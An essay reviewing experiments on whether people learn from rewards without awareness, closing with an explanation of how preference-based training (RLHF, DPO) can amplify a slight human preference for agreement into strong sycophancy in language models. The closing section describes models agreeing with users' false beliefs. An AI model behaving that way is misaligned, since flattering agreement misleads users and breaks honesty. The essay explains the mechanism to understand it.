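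A murmur of approval is an unusually clear cue of this kind. If it follows every plural noun, it may reward the speaker, but it also reveals what the experimenter hopes to hear. The experimenter cannot easily give the reward without the hint. A speaker who acts on the hint may care nothing for the murmur and say more plurals only because she thinks that is her task.

The same wish to help can lead people to hide what they know. Orne observed that the participant and the experimenter both have an interest in the participant appearing naive, since otherwise the session is wasted. Corneille and Lush cite a 2008 study by Austin Lee Nichols and Jon Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, and none admitted knowing it in the interview afterwards. The people most eager to help in a verbal conditioning experiment may therefore change their speech the most and then say they noticed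 nothing, so an experimenter would count them as evidence of learning without awareness.

Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, tried to separate knowing the contingency from knowing what the experimenter expected, using a procedure that did not involve approval. At the University of Nebraska, 288 students saw nonsense syllables on a screen and heard a word after each. Pleasant words always followed one syllable and unpleasant words followed another ("yof" and "wuh", respectively, for half the students). The students then rated how pleasant the syllables were. Earlier experimenters had found that the ratings moved towards the pleasantness of the paired words, and concluded that they had conditioned an attitude.

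Page scored the difference between the two ratings from −6 to +6, with positive scores in the direction of the pairing. Students who had noticed neither the pairing nor its purpose averaged almost exactly zero. Eighteen students had noticed the pairing but had not realised, before rating the syllables, how the experimenter expected them to respond, and they averaged 0.11. Those who knew both averaged 4.6. Seven students who said they had seen what the experimenter wanted and resisted showed no conditioning. In an earlier study by Page that used familiar names, one woman rated the name Bill bad although it was her husband's. She explained that she didn't really dislike it, but "for purposes of this experiment, I marked Bill bad."

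These groups closely match the steps in Dulany's theory. The eighteen had a belief about the contingency but none about what they were supposed to do, and the seven had both beliefs but not the intention. Only people with all three changed their ratings. Page's evidence has the usual weakness that the questionnaire came last, so students who had given extreme ratings may have explained them afterwards by saying they knew what the experimenter wanted. Page asked when each idea had occurred to them and excluded those who said it came too late, but that also relied on memory. Insko and Oakes had found in an earlier experiment that knowing the experimenter's expectations added nothing to knowing the contingency.

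Experiments that reward opinions are especially open to Page's explanation. A respondent who hears "good" whenever she favours pay television can tell which side the interviewer is on, as Ostrom and Goldstein's participants could. If she then gives more favourable answers to be pleasant or to help with the study, she will express the approved opinion more often, just as she would if approval had strengthened a habit. But she is complying deliberately, and her private view of pay television may not have changed.

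Verplanck's conversation partners did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been trying to confirm its hypothesis. But people have similar reasons to oblige each other in ordinary conversation, and they know from long practice how to keep a friend agreeable. Corneille and Lush point out that people who comply with demand characteristics may be pretending, but may also come to have the experience the situation seems to call for.

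One way to tell compliance from a lasting change is to ask again when the approving person has gone, as Insko did. A week later, the students still leaned towards the approved side of the Aloha Week question, so politeness on the telephone can't fully explain their answers. Greenspoon, Taffel and most of those who followed them measured speech only while the approving person was still in the room.

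## Can reward shape features of speech that the speaker is not attending to?

In 1969 the psychologists Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer suggested that experiments kept linking conditioning with awareness because the usual methods led participants to treat the task as a problem, which some of them solved. A student who is saying words for a psychologist and hears an occasional murmur has little to think about except what the murmur is for.

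The best evidence for conditioning without awareness comes from experiments that rewarded something people rarely monitor in themselves, such as the loudness of their voice, while giving them a different puzzle to work on. The reward could be obvious, as long as people didn't notice its connection with their own behaviour.

### A twitch too small to feel

*Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects* (Hefferline, Keenan and Harford, 1959), the precedent, reported an experiment on thumb twitches rather than speech. Each of the twelve adults lay back in a chair listening to music, with electrodes on the left hand. For each person the experimenter chose a thumb twitch that was too small to see and occurred no more than once every minute or two. For the next hour a loud hum spoiled the music. Whenever the chosen twitch showed on a meter, the experimenter pressed a key that silenced the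 hum for 15 seconds, or delayed its return by 15 seconds if it was already silent.

Three of the twelve participants thought the study was about the effect of noise on bodily tension and that they only had to listen. All three twitched more and more often. When interviewed afterwards, they still believed the noise had been out of their control, and they seemed astounded to learn otherwise.

Three more participants knew that some invisible movement would stop the hum, and tried to find it. Two soon gave up, and were conditioned anyway. The third claimed that the way to stop the hum was to make subtle rowing movements with both hands, wriggle the ankles, shift the jaw to the left, breathe out and wait. Rowing with both hands probably tenses the left thumb from time to time, so this may have been a correlated hypothesis.

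Another three knew that the response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb. Two of them made so many deliberate twitches that the small ones had little chance to occur, and they showed no conditioning. The last three had the same information and could also watch their own twitches on a meter for the first half hour. They earned far more silence than anyone else, even after the meter was removed. These results, from the original records, contradict the claim in ABAI's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, an essay from an association of behaviour analysts, that all four groups performed similarly and that awareness therefore added nothing.

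The experiment has other weaknesses. Twenty-four people took part, but faulty equipment, electrical interference and fidgeting ruined half the records. The experimenter also judged each twitch by eye, knowing what result was expected. Still, learning seems to explain the twitching better than tension caused by the loud hum. For the next ten minutes, the hum played continuously and twitching no longer stopped it. According to ABAI, the people who had believed they were only listening then twitched less. If the hum had been causing the twitches, they should have continued.

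### The interviewer who was being conditioned

Rosenfeld and Baer applied the same strategy to speech by misleading a graduate student about his role in the experiment. The student had agreed to interview people about social questions such as the Vietnam War. He believed that he was the experimenter and that his job was to pick one of the interviewee's mannerisms and make it more frequent by nodding. The interviewee occasionally rubbed his chin, so the student began to nod whenever he did.

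The interviewee was in fact working for Rosenfeld and Baer. Like most interviewers, the student kept the talk going with small prompts, including "yeah" and "mm-hmm". The interviewee rubbed his chin after each "yeah" in some periods, after each "mm-hmm" in others, and at random in the baseline periods. Each chin rub was a small success for the student, who was trying to produce them. One of the rewarded responses, "mm-hmm", was the reward Greenspoon had used in 1955.

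The student came to favour whichever prompt brought the chin rubs, and the interviewee reversed this preference seven times. Rosenfeld and Baer questioned the student frequently. He had several theories about why his nodding sometimes seemed to work better, but none involved his own prompts. When they told him what had happened, he could hardly believe it.

The case resembles Verplanck's story of the acquaintance who conditioned him, but it is much better documented. The graduate student was thinking about conditioning throughout but did not suspect that he was the one being conditioned.

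Repeated reversals are strong evidence that the chin rubs caused the change. A person's way of talking may drift over an hour as he relaxes or gets bored, but drift would be unlikely to change direction each time the rule changes. If each change had been equally likely to go either way by chance, the probability of all seven following the rule would have been one in 128. This assumes that the interviewee did not time his switches by what he heard. If he waited until "yeah" was at its most frequent before rewarding "mm-hmm" instead, "yeah" would often have become less common afterward even if the chin rubs had no effect.

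The reversals also make correlated hypotheses a less likely explanation. If the student had thought that the interviewee rubbed his chin more when the interview felt informal, he might have said "yeah" more often, but this would have earned him fewer rewards once "mm-hmm" became the rewarded prompt. To follow the reward through seven reversals, he would have needed a series of different useful ideas, and would have had to hide them all from people who repeatedly asked what he thought.

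A live accomplice knows which prompt he is supposed to reward, so he may also reward it by looking more interested when he hears it. In 1970 Rosenfeld and Baer published a version that replaced the interviewee with tape recordings, which can't smile or lean forward at the right moment. Fluent speech served as the reward for two people.

Three people are too few to show how common the effect is. A single case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can be conditioned without awareness, but only if the person really was unaware, and the only evidence of that is his word. Rosenfeld and Baer acknowledged that their success varied from person to person, and they concluded only that such conditioning can occur in some people. They thought the differences might depend partly on the setting and partly on how each person normally used the words in question. For example, an interviewer who says "yeah"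 only when he agrees, and "mm-hmm" when he means "go on", can't swap them without changing his meaning. Chance may also have contributed to the successes, since anyone who tries a procedure on enough people will find some whose speech happens to change at the right times.

### Reading the experimenter's mind

By the 1990s most studies with adequate tests of awareness had failed to find any effect of reward on people who were unaware of the contingency. Lieberman et al. (1998), in *Reinforcement without awareness*, acknowledged this and set out to make the contingency as unobtrusive as possible. They told participants that the experiment was about extrasensory perception and asked them to say, on each trial, which of two words the experimenter was thinking of. The experimenter was actually thinking of neither word, and whether an answer counted as correct depended on how loudly the participant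 said it.

The cover story makes people want to be right, so hearing "correct" matters more to them than a stray murmur would. It also gives them a reason not to look for a rule in their own behaviour, because they believe the answer is in someone else's head. In both of the paper's experiments, people gave answers at the rewarded loudness significantly more often as the trials went on, yet they reported no awareness of any relationship between what they did and whether they were right.

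Loudness is a flawed response to condition because it rises with confidence. Suppose loud answers are the correct ones. A woman who thinks her telepathy works best when she feels sure of herself will speak louder on the trials where she feels sure, and so be right more often. Her correlated hypothesis is about a feeling, so she may not mention it when asked about her behaviour. More simply, being told she is right may make her bolder and therefore louder, whatever the rule. Rewarding quiet answers would separate these explanations from conditioning, since confidence should then make people do worse.

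In a second paper titled *Reinforcement without awareness*, Lieberman et al. (1998) kept the story about extrasensory perception but counted an answer as correct if the chosen word contained a double letter. For example, "pillow" would be correct if the choice were between "pillow" and "garden". This avoids the difficulty, because feeling confident gives nobody a reason to prefer double letters. Three experiments again found learning without reported awareness.

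Bizo and Sweeney (2005), in *Use of an ESP cover story facilitates reinforcement without awareness*, repeated the procedure with better controls. They praised one group for choosing words with a double letter and another for choosing words without one. A third group received praise in a random order fixed in advance. By the end of the session, the first two groups each chose their rewarded kind of word significantly more often than the other, while the third group chose both equally often. So people did not simply like double letters, and praise alone did not push them either way. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the participants reported the rule.

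That questionnaire, as usual, may have missed partly correct ideas. Double letters may be more common in longer words, for instance, so someone who had begun to choose the longer word could have been rewarded more often than chance without thinking about spelling. But it is harder to think of a wrong rule that leads to double letters as reliably as staying within a category leads to plural nouns, particularly for people who believe they are receiving thoughts.

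### Testing hypotheses in an uncomfortable chair

Lieberman et al. also found that the learning did not occur when they encouraged people to test irrelevant hypotheses or when people sat in an uncomfortable chair. They speculated that learning without awareness may be more likely when people are relaxed, and that both changes had kept people from relaxing.

A 1971 experiment by Marvin Levine shows how thoroughly a wrong idea can block learning. College students chose between the letters A and B on every trial, and A was always correct. Students who started with this problem needed about three trials. Others had first worked through six problems in which the correct letter followed a long repeating sequence, such as AABAAABABB. Of these, 81% failed to solve the new problem in 115 trials, and near the end they were still choosing A only 53% of the time. Hearing that they were right after every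 A had not strengthened the response.

Levine's students were presumably still searching for a sequence, and a sequence determines the next letter. The same may have happened with the double letters. A participant who suspects that the experimenter is alternating between the first and second words has already decided what to say, so a slight leaning towards "pillow" can make no difference. Two of Hefferline's participants twitched deliberately, which likewise kept them from making the response that would have helped them. Rosenfeld and Baer's interviewer also had many irrelevant hypotheses and was conditioned all the same, but his hypotheses were about his nods and another man's chin, so he could not use them to choose between "yeah" and "mm-hmm".

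If this is right, learning depends on whether a hypothesis controls the rewarded response, not on whether the person is relaxed. Encouraging people to test ideas about which word to choose should then stop them learning to choose words with double letters, but not stop them learning to speak more loudly. If learning depended on relaxation, both kinds would suffer. Hefferline's volunteers, who lay back listening to music, fit the relaxation account well enough between bursts of noise. The interviewer fits it less well, because he was running an interview, watching for a mannerism and answering questions about his progress.

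It is harder to explain why people did not learn in the uncomfortable chair. Discomfort may take up attention that even this sort of learning needs. The effect may also be so small that it reaches significance in only some experiments, in which case the chair could be a coincidence. Researchers can blame almost any failure to repeat the result on a lack of relaxation. That explanation would be more convincing if someone measured how relaxed people were beforehand and predicted from that who would learn.

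A similar difficulty had arisen earlier with an experiment by Hayes and Broadbent, described in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994). People tried to make a simulated person on a computer behave in a friendly way. When the computer's attitude depended on what they had just typed, they could describe the rule accurately. When it depended on what they had typed the time before, they described it poorly. After Hayes and Broadbent changed the rule, having to produce random letters or digits at the same time seemed to make it harder for people to adjust with the easily described rule but not with the obscure one, as if deliberate thought normally interfered with a separate, unconscious kind of learning. Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993 and found no sign of this pattern.

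Distracting people also doesn't guarantee that they will learn without noticing. The experimenters in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* disguised the link between a signal and an air puff well, by mixing two reaction-time tasks so that a picture from one signalled the puff from the other. People who missed the link did not learn to blink at the signal. The experiment did not reward anything people did, so it doesn't contradict the work on double letters, but it suggests that hiding a contingency is not enough.

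The results of the experiments with the cover story are still unusually consistent for this field, and different researchers have repeated one of the experiments. They make it likely that reward can sometimes change a feature of speech that the speaker is not thinking about. But they don't show that the early experiments found the same effect. Greenspoon's students and Taffel's patients faced a psychologist who gave them an odd task and made unexplained noises, and many of them must have wondered why. If wondering about the right response prevents this kind of learning, such learning probably explains little of what they did.

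### Is agreeing more like loudness or like choosing a word?

Some agreement is a deliberate choice. When an interviewer reads a woman a statement about pay television and asks whether she agrees, she is attending to her answer. She knows which side she has taken and, as Ostrom and Goldstein found, she can often tell which side the interviewer favours. Her answer is more like choosing a pronoun in Taffel's task than like speaking loudly. The evidence that people learn to make such choices without awareness is poor, and Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969) found none in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*.

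But people also agree in ways they hardly notice. They say "yeah" sooner or more warmly, let a doubtful claim pass, or begin an objection with "I may be wrong, but". A listener's pleasure might well strengthen these habits. Rosenfeld and Baer's interviewer learned to say "yeah", a word of assent, more often. But he used it in place of "mm-hmm" to keep the other man talking, and it did not commit him to any opinion about the Vietnam War. The friends of Verplanck's students came to use openings like "I think" more often, which may have been a habit of the same kind. This evidence suggests that approval might make people sound more agreeable without their noticing, but it does not show that they will take the approved side of a question.

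The double letters suggest a third possibility. People chose each word on purpose and knew which one they had chosen, but they did not notice what the chosen words had in common. Someone might know what she has said on each of a dozen subjects without noticing that she has sided with her companion on nearly all of them. She would probably notice if they talked only about capital punishment, but she could more easily miss it over a long evening in which the subject keeps changing and her companion only hints at his views.

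The double-agent procedure could test this. The interviewee would offer opinions on both sides of each question and rub his chin whenever the interviewer endorsed one. An interviewer who endorsed them all would have to contradict himself. After a while, the interviewee would rub his chin only when the interviewer disagreed. If the interviewer agreed more when agreement brought chin rubs and disagreed more when disagreement did, and could offer only theories about his nodding, that would be good evidence that people can learn to agree without noticing that agreement is rewarded.

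## How strong is the evidence for learning without awareness today?

In 1974, William Brewer published the review he had sent to his colleagues in 1972, as *There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans*. Skinner's operant conditioning relies on rewards, while in Pavlov's classical conditioning one event signals another, as a tone might signal a shock. In his covering letter, Brewer explained that he had found no evidence for "unconscious, automatic conditioning". He accepted that people respond to rewards and signals, but argued that only a theory that included awareness and expectation could account for the results. Many psychologists hoped to explain complicated behaviour with the laws of conditioning, which would be difficult if even the simplest learning depended on what people thought.

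Shanks and St. John reviewed the evidence again in 1994 and agreed with Brewer about both kinds of conditioning. Much of the support they describe comes from experiments with electric shocks, in which the response is a slight increase in sweating. In 1973 Grings and his colleagues showed people two signals, one of which came before a shock, until they sweated more at that signal than at the other. The experimenters then announced that the shocks would now follow the other signal. On the first trial afterward, people responded to the signal that had been safe and not to the one that had come before the shocks. If each shock had automatically strengthened a response, the announcement should not have cancelled it.

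Other experimenters recorded what people expected while they were learning. In 1992, Lovibond's participants watched slides of flowers and mushrooms and moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock at each moment. Some never came to expect the shock more after one slide than after the other, and their sweating did not differ between the slides either. Marinkovic and her colleagues instead disguised the connection by giving people a memory test for smells, in which one smell also signalled a shock. Only those who noticed the connection became conditioned, and there was some evidence that their sweating increased only after they had noticed.

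Sweating has an advantage over speech as a measure because few people can sweat on request. A student who guesses what the experimenter wants can say more plural nouns to be obliging, but politeness does not explain why awareness and conditioning occurred together in the sweating experiments. However, expecting a shock is enough to make people sweat. These experiments show that the response follows the expectation, but a murmur of approval might still lead a speaker to use a word more often without expecting anything.

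### Asking the right question, and asking it well enough

Shanks and St. John set two requirements for claims of learning without awareness. The information criterion requires the researcher to ask about the information that actually changed the person's behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires the question to bring out all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the behaviour does.

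They illustrated both with a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and his colleagues. People pressed a key to show which quarter of a screen a target had appeared in. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's position on the seventh depended on its positions on four of the earlier ones. Over thousands of sets people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule. Nobody could describe the rule, but people could become faster by learning only part of it. The position on the sixth trial alone made two quarters of the screen twice as likely as the other two on the seventh. The experimenters asked for a complete sequence, so they would have counted a person who had noticed only this as unaware.

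The experiment's test of awareness also lacked sensitivity. People pressed the keys with the screen in front of them, having just seen the previous targets, but they had to answer the questions from memory alone. People recognise many things they cannot recall unaided, so a question without such reminders will miss some of what they know. Shanks and St. John propose making the test of awareness as similar as possible to the task and changing only the instructions.

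Asking people during the task avoids the problem of forgetting, but the questions may themselves make people aware. Frank Baeyens and his colleagues studied whether people come to like a neutral picture that appears with a pleasant one. People seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings when the researchers tested them only at the end, and of 77% when the researchers also asked during the learning. This strengthens the suspicion that writing down their thoughts helped DeNike's participants find the rule.

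Greenspoon's plural-noun study fails the information criterion because his questions would have missed a correlated hypothesis such as "stay in this category". Shanks and St. John compare this criterion to the idea of correlated hypotheses. The study also fails the sensitivity criterion because the students had to answer from memory.

A more sensitive test might be to show the student pairs such as "shoes" and "shoe" and ask which word would have drawn a murmur of approval. But if approval had strengthened her habit of saying plurals, she might choose "shoes" because it felt right, without knowing why. The test would then count her habit as awareness. Critics made a similar objection to such tests in research on artificial grammars, where people learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules. Shanks and St. John thought unconscious influences were unlikely to matter much there,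 but conceded that this was a strong assumption and might be wrong.

They also accept that people often learn things they cannot put into words, but they reject the inference that someone who could not state a rule must have learned it unconsciously. If awareness means being able to state the rule, Greenspoon's result could be sound, but his students might still have chosen correctly between "shoes" and "shoe" and known that they were not guessing.

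### Why it misleads to pick out the unaware people

Greenspoon and many later experimenters analysed only the people they judged unaware. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) explains why this procedure can produce apparent learning without awareness even when no such learning has occurred.

Any test score is partly luck. Suppose that people take a test of awareness on which guessing gives 50%, and that the group averages 60%. Suppose also that the test has a reliability of 0.5, which means that half the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and half reflects chance. The best estimate of someone's true score then lies halfway between that person's own score and the group average. For someone who scored 50%, it is

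60 + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = 55%.

If a researcher classes everyone who scores 50% on the test as unaware, the group will still know something on average, because some of them knew part of the answer and had bad luck. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. If the group then shows a little learning, this knowledge may be the reason.

Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.28). Their performance averaged 101 on a scale where zero meant no learning. Those who scored zero or below on awareness still averaged 64, which a researcher could easily have reported as strong unconscious learning. Shanks and his colleagues had already found that models in which a single source of knowledge drives both measures could produce the same pattern.

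Studies have used generous cut-offs for counting people as unaware. In a much-cited experiment on eyeblink conditioning, Robert Clark and Larry Squire asked people 17 questions about how the signals and the puffs of air were related, and classed anyone with 12 or fewer correct answers as unaware.

Researchers can avoid selecting participants by showing that the whole group was unaware, but a small study can easily miss real awareness. Miguel Vadillo and two colleagues, including Shanks, pooled 67 visual search experiments. In each, the researchers had found no significant awareness and concluded that learning was unconscious. The pooled results showed a small but clear degree of awareness, 0.16 of a standard deviation. A typical test in these experiments had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect.

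The selection error matters most when the group's average is well above chance, because the scores of the supposedly unaware people then regress towards a higher average. It should therefore be a greater problem in verbal conditioning experiments that use Taffel's sentence cards, where many people work out the rule, than in those on extrasensory perception and double letters, where nobody reported the rule.

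The error can only make people judged unaware look as though they have learned, so it weakens positive findings such as Crowne and Strickland's. It cannot explain why the participants judged unaware in Levin's and DeNike's experiments did no better than the controls, because any who were actually aware should have raised the group's average.

Not everyone accepts that the problem is so serious. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin challenged Shanks's argument in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defended it. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping post hoc selection but counting people as unaware only when their answers give positive evidence that they know nothing. At a 2025 conference, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer called such selection a sampling fallacy and recommended looking instead for conditions that affect awareness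 and behaviour differently.

### Rewards for responding to symbols nobody can see

Recent work on reward has mostly tried to guarantee unawareness in advance. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and his colleagues used masking, flashing a symbol on a screen between two patterned images that keep people from seeing it. Participants then chose whether to press a key, which won money after one symbol and lost it after another. The experimenters told them to follow their gut feeling and showed them the result each time. The team reported that people learned to press for the winning symbol, and some other researchers reported similar results.

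The finding has not held up well. In *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (2018), Reber, Samimizad and Mormann gave 29 people in Bonn a version of the task in which they could earn up to €30. They added visual noise to the pictures to adjust their visibility for each person, and found no evidence of learning after accounting for what people could consciously see. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021), Skora, Yeomans and colleagues tried to make the original task more sensitive. They also ran a second version in which the hidden stimulus, the action and the outcome overlapped in time, in case the delay between them had prevented learning. In both experiments, the data supported the conclusion that people had not learned. Skora's group reported further failures to find learning in 2022 and 2023.

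*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) compared visible and hidden symbols in the same people. Participants had 70 trials to learn when to press and when to hold back, and won or lost a token each time. The study measured learning by sensitivity, which is zero when someone presses equally often for both symbols. Average sensitivity was 0.03 with hidden symbols and 2.90 with visible ones, which is about what someone would score by pressing for 93% of the winning symbols and 7% of the losing ones.

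To test whether people need to see the symbols only while learning, Skora and her colleagues let people learn the symbols in plain view and then hid them. Performance fell to −0.26, which did not differ reliably from zero. They also had to discard trials on which people had seen something, and participants who saw too much. Shanks criticised this kind of selection, but it would tend to create the appearance of unconscious learning, and they found none.

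One incidental result is closer to verbal conditioning. When the symbols were hidden, people tended to repeat a response that had won on the previous trial, doing so 56% to 60% of the time. The evidence for this tendency was strong in only one of the three stages. If the tendency is real, winning made people more likely to repeat the response, but they knew what they had done and that they had won, so they may have repeated it on purpose.

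Habits might be different, since people often say they act on them without thinking. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people for 400 trials to take or refuse ice creams according to which symbol appeared. They then changed which ice cream earned points, so the old response was still correct for two symbols but wrong for the other two. They registered their main analyses in advance, and 75 people remained after exclusions.

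With visible symbols, the old habits interfered. People were right 86% of the time when the habit was still correct, but only 67% of the time when they had to switch to refusing and 54% when they had to switch to taking. With hidden symbols, the habit made no difference. People correctly took the ice cream 46% of the time when this matched their training and 44% when it did not, and they correctly refused it 56% of the time in both cases. They refused slightly more often than they took, whatever the symbol had been. This suggests that a response can become automatic and still depend on seeing its trigger.

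These studies bear only indirectly on Greenspoon's. Someone who can't see the symbols lacks the information needed to decide when to press. Greenspoon's students heard all of the experimenter's murmurs and their own words, and missed only what the rewarded words had in common. It is quite possible that people can learn from a pattern they haven't noticed in things they hear clearly, even if they can't learn from a symbol hidden from them. The masking experiments count against the idea that reward works on people without involving their conscious perception, but few people's arguments in the old dispute depended on that idea.

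### The strongest recent case for unconscious conditioning

The best evidence on the other side also comes from hidden stimuli, though it does not involve reward. Greenwald and De Houwer (2017), in *Unconscious Conditioning*, flashed meaningless four-consonant strings just before familiar words. For a given person, the string DHJF might always come before men's names and GKQX always before women's. The person had to sort each name by pressing a key within a 133-millisecond window, a pace that caused many errors. After at least 192 pairings, the experimenters began pairing the strings and names at random. If people had learned the original pairing, they should have made more errors when DHJF came before a woman's name.

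People performed better when the pairing held, provided the string had been on the screen for at least 58 milliseconds. Eight of the nine tests at those durations were significant by a strict standard, and there was no effect at 42 milliseconds or less. In the largest experiment that questioned people about the pairings, their answers were no better than guesses. The effects were small, typically corresponding to about 4% to 8% better accuracy.

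Jan De Houwer's collaboration adds to the paper's credibility. He had argued in print that conditioning requires awareness, and he agreed to become a co-author only if the result replicated in his laboratory in Ghent, which it did in 2013 with 32 people.

Greenwald and De Houwer also avoided picking out unaware participants. They plotted each person's conditioning against how well that person could identify the hidden strings, then fitted a line to estimate conditioning at zero visibility. This method can also mislead, because an unreliable measure of visibility flattens the line and raises its predicted value at zero. They acknowledged this problem and examined it with simulated data.

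Their result and Skora's don't necessarily conflict. Skora's average effect was 0.03, with an uncertainty range of about −0.11 to 0.17, while Greenwald and De Houwer discuss effects of 0.10 to 0.20 on a similar, though not strictly comparable, scale. An experiment like Skora's could miss an effect that small, but it would almost certainly have detected the effect of 0.7 that her group had estimated from Pessiglione's original report.

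In the paper's second series of experiments, people could see the letters clearly, instead of seeing a blur for 75 milliseconds. This series is more relevant to verbal conditioning, where the speaker hears every "mmm-hmm." Conditioning was strongly related to whether people knew the pairing, and it did not occur in people who did not know it.

Hidden words have occasionally produced learning with shocks as well. Núñez and de Vicente (2004), in *Unconscious Learning. Conditioning to Subliminal Visual Stimuli*, used masked Spanish words such as "Magnesio" (magnesium) as the signal. Conditioning occurred in 50% of the people who could not tell whether a word had appeared, 11% of those who could tell something was there but could not read it, and 58% of those who could read it. It is hard to see why seeing slightly more should have made learning so much less likely in the middle group, and the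 first experiment had only 18 people in each group.

### Security guards and cartoon characters

Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced another well-known procedure, the surveillance task, in 2001. As in verbal conditioning, participants can see everything and miss only the pattern. They play a security guard who watches a stream of words and images for particular targets. Among the other items, one Pokémon character always appears with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Olson and Fazio found that people came to prefer the first character even if they could not report the pairings afterwards.

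Twelve laboratories in ten countries repeated Olson and Fazio's experiment with 1,478 people, and Moran and colleagues published the results in 2021. They used four tests of awareness to decide whom to exclude. With Olson and Fazio's original test, they found a small but significant preference of about 0.12 of a standard deviation. They found no significant preference with the other three. Olson and Fazio considered this a successful replication, but some of their co-authors disagreed.

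Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* They pointed out that the original test counted people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings in answer to open questions, which removed only 8% of participants. Another 23% had said something relevant, for example that one of the characters kept appearing with nice pictures, but still counted as unaware. When Kurdi and colleagues removed everyone who was aware by any of the four tests, the remaining 665 people had an average preference of zero, with a margin of about 0.1 either way.

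This is the old problem of the correlated hypothesis on a much larger scale, because a person who has noticed only the pleasant pairing knows enough to prefer that character. The four awareness tests were also poor. Almost half the participants gave inconsistent results across them, and the proportion judged aware on one test ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another.

But the strict exclusion may have removed some of the effect it was meant to detect. In two of the four tests, people were told that one character might have appeared with positive images and another with negative ones. Someone who had come to like a character without knowing why could reasonably guess that it had appeared with the positive images, and would then be excluded as aware. Kurdi and colleagues thought it acceptable to lose some unaware people as long as enough remained. That is true only if the people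 they lost had no stronger preferences than the people they kept. This objection is weaker against the stricter version of Olson and Fazio's own test, which used open questions and left a preference of only 0.05.

### What a modern plural-noun experiment would need

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, would rule out comparisons chosen after the results were in, like Mandler and Kaplan's. Researchers preregistering an experiment on plural nouns would have to specify which beliefs count as awareness, including whether partly correct ones do, and how they will handle data from participants who hold them.

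A new study could reward one group for plural nouns and another for an unrelated class of words, and count both classes in everyone, as Wilson and Verplanck did with travel and living things. Someone who does not know which group a speaker belongs to could score the recordings. Afterwards the researchers could ask open questions and then have participants choose between pairs of words, to get both a strict and a generous measure of awareness. They could also tell a separate group the rule beforehand, as Richman and colleagues did, and see how many of them the questions fail to identify as knowing it.

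Giving participants something else to think about would also help, although results with this approach are mixed. Núñez and de Vicente note that Svartdal and Mortensen found learning without signs of awareness in 1993 after leading people to expect a different rule, whereas Shanks and Dickinson did not find it in 1991.

Above all, the experiment would need many more people than the early ones had. Across published studies of the surveillance task, the average effect on supposedly unaware people was about 0.2 standard deviations, before correcting for unpublished failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between a rewarded group and a control group, researchers would need about 400 unaware people in each. With 40 in each, they would have the same chance only if the difference were at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Dulany's group with no hypothesis had far fewer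 than 40 people.

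## How does reward training make a language model agree more?

Psychologists still disagree about whether people can learn from a reward without knowing what earns it, partly because they have to infer what happened inside the learner. Language model developers, however, wrote the training procedure, so they can say exactly how a reward changes the model.

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or part of a word. Its choices depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict a huge amount of existing text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it with rewards.

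### From people's choices to a changed model

In preference-based training, the model writes two or more answers to the same question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. People read the answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines how often people should prefer one answer to the other:

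chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit people's choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A training program changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers normally penalize the model for departing too far from its starting version, which helps keep it from producing strange text that happens to score well. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the weights using pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

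If people choose agreeing answers a little more often than correcting ones, agreement gets higher scores and training makes it more frequent. The model doesn't need to represent the rule that agreement earns a higher score, or intend to please anyone. In this kind of training, the score need not appear in the text the model reads. The training program uses it to make whatever scored well more likely. But Greenspoon's students heard every murmur and could wonder about its purpose.

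A model may come to represent the rule anyway, but that doesn't mean it could report the rule. It is also disputed whether language models have conscious states at all. The argument here holds either way, because it concerns only what the procedure needs to work.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known formula for the model that best balances score against penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/b), where b is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one.

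Suppose that a user states a false belief and that the model either agrees or corrects it. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores d more than every correcting one. The formula then reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(d/b)

A model that starts by agreeing 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If d is 0.1 and b is 0.05, then d/b is 2, and training multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise to about 11, so the model agrees 92% of the time.

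By the formula for people's choices, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. The trained model's answers are less evenly split, because training favours the higher-scoring answer and only the penalty limits this. With a penalty ten times as strong, agreement would rise only to 65%. If people slightly preferred correction instead, so that d was −0.1, agreement would fall to 17% under the original penalty.

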